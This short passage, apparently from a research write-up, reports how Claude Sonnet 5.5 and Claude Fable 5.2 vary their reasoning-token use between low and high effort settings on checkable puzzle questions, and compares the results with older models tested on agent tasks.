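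With some of the newest models, the test couldn't distinguish the effort levels at a reasonable cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same result at both levels in 29 of 30 pairs. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly solved a problem about the digits of a 3,840-digit number at low effort, using 15,680 reasoning tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw Fable's results differ between levels only once, on a counting problem it got wrong at low effort with about 11,000 tokens and right at high effort with about 22,000.

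Fable 5.2 already adjusts its token use to the problem on these puzzles, even at low effort. The older models that Sun and colleagues tested on long agent tasks did this much less. But Zhang and colleagues used single questions whose answers software could check, so Fable 5.2 may still use more tokens than it needs when it works as an agent at high effort.
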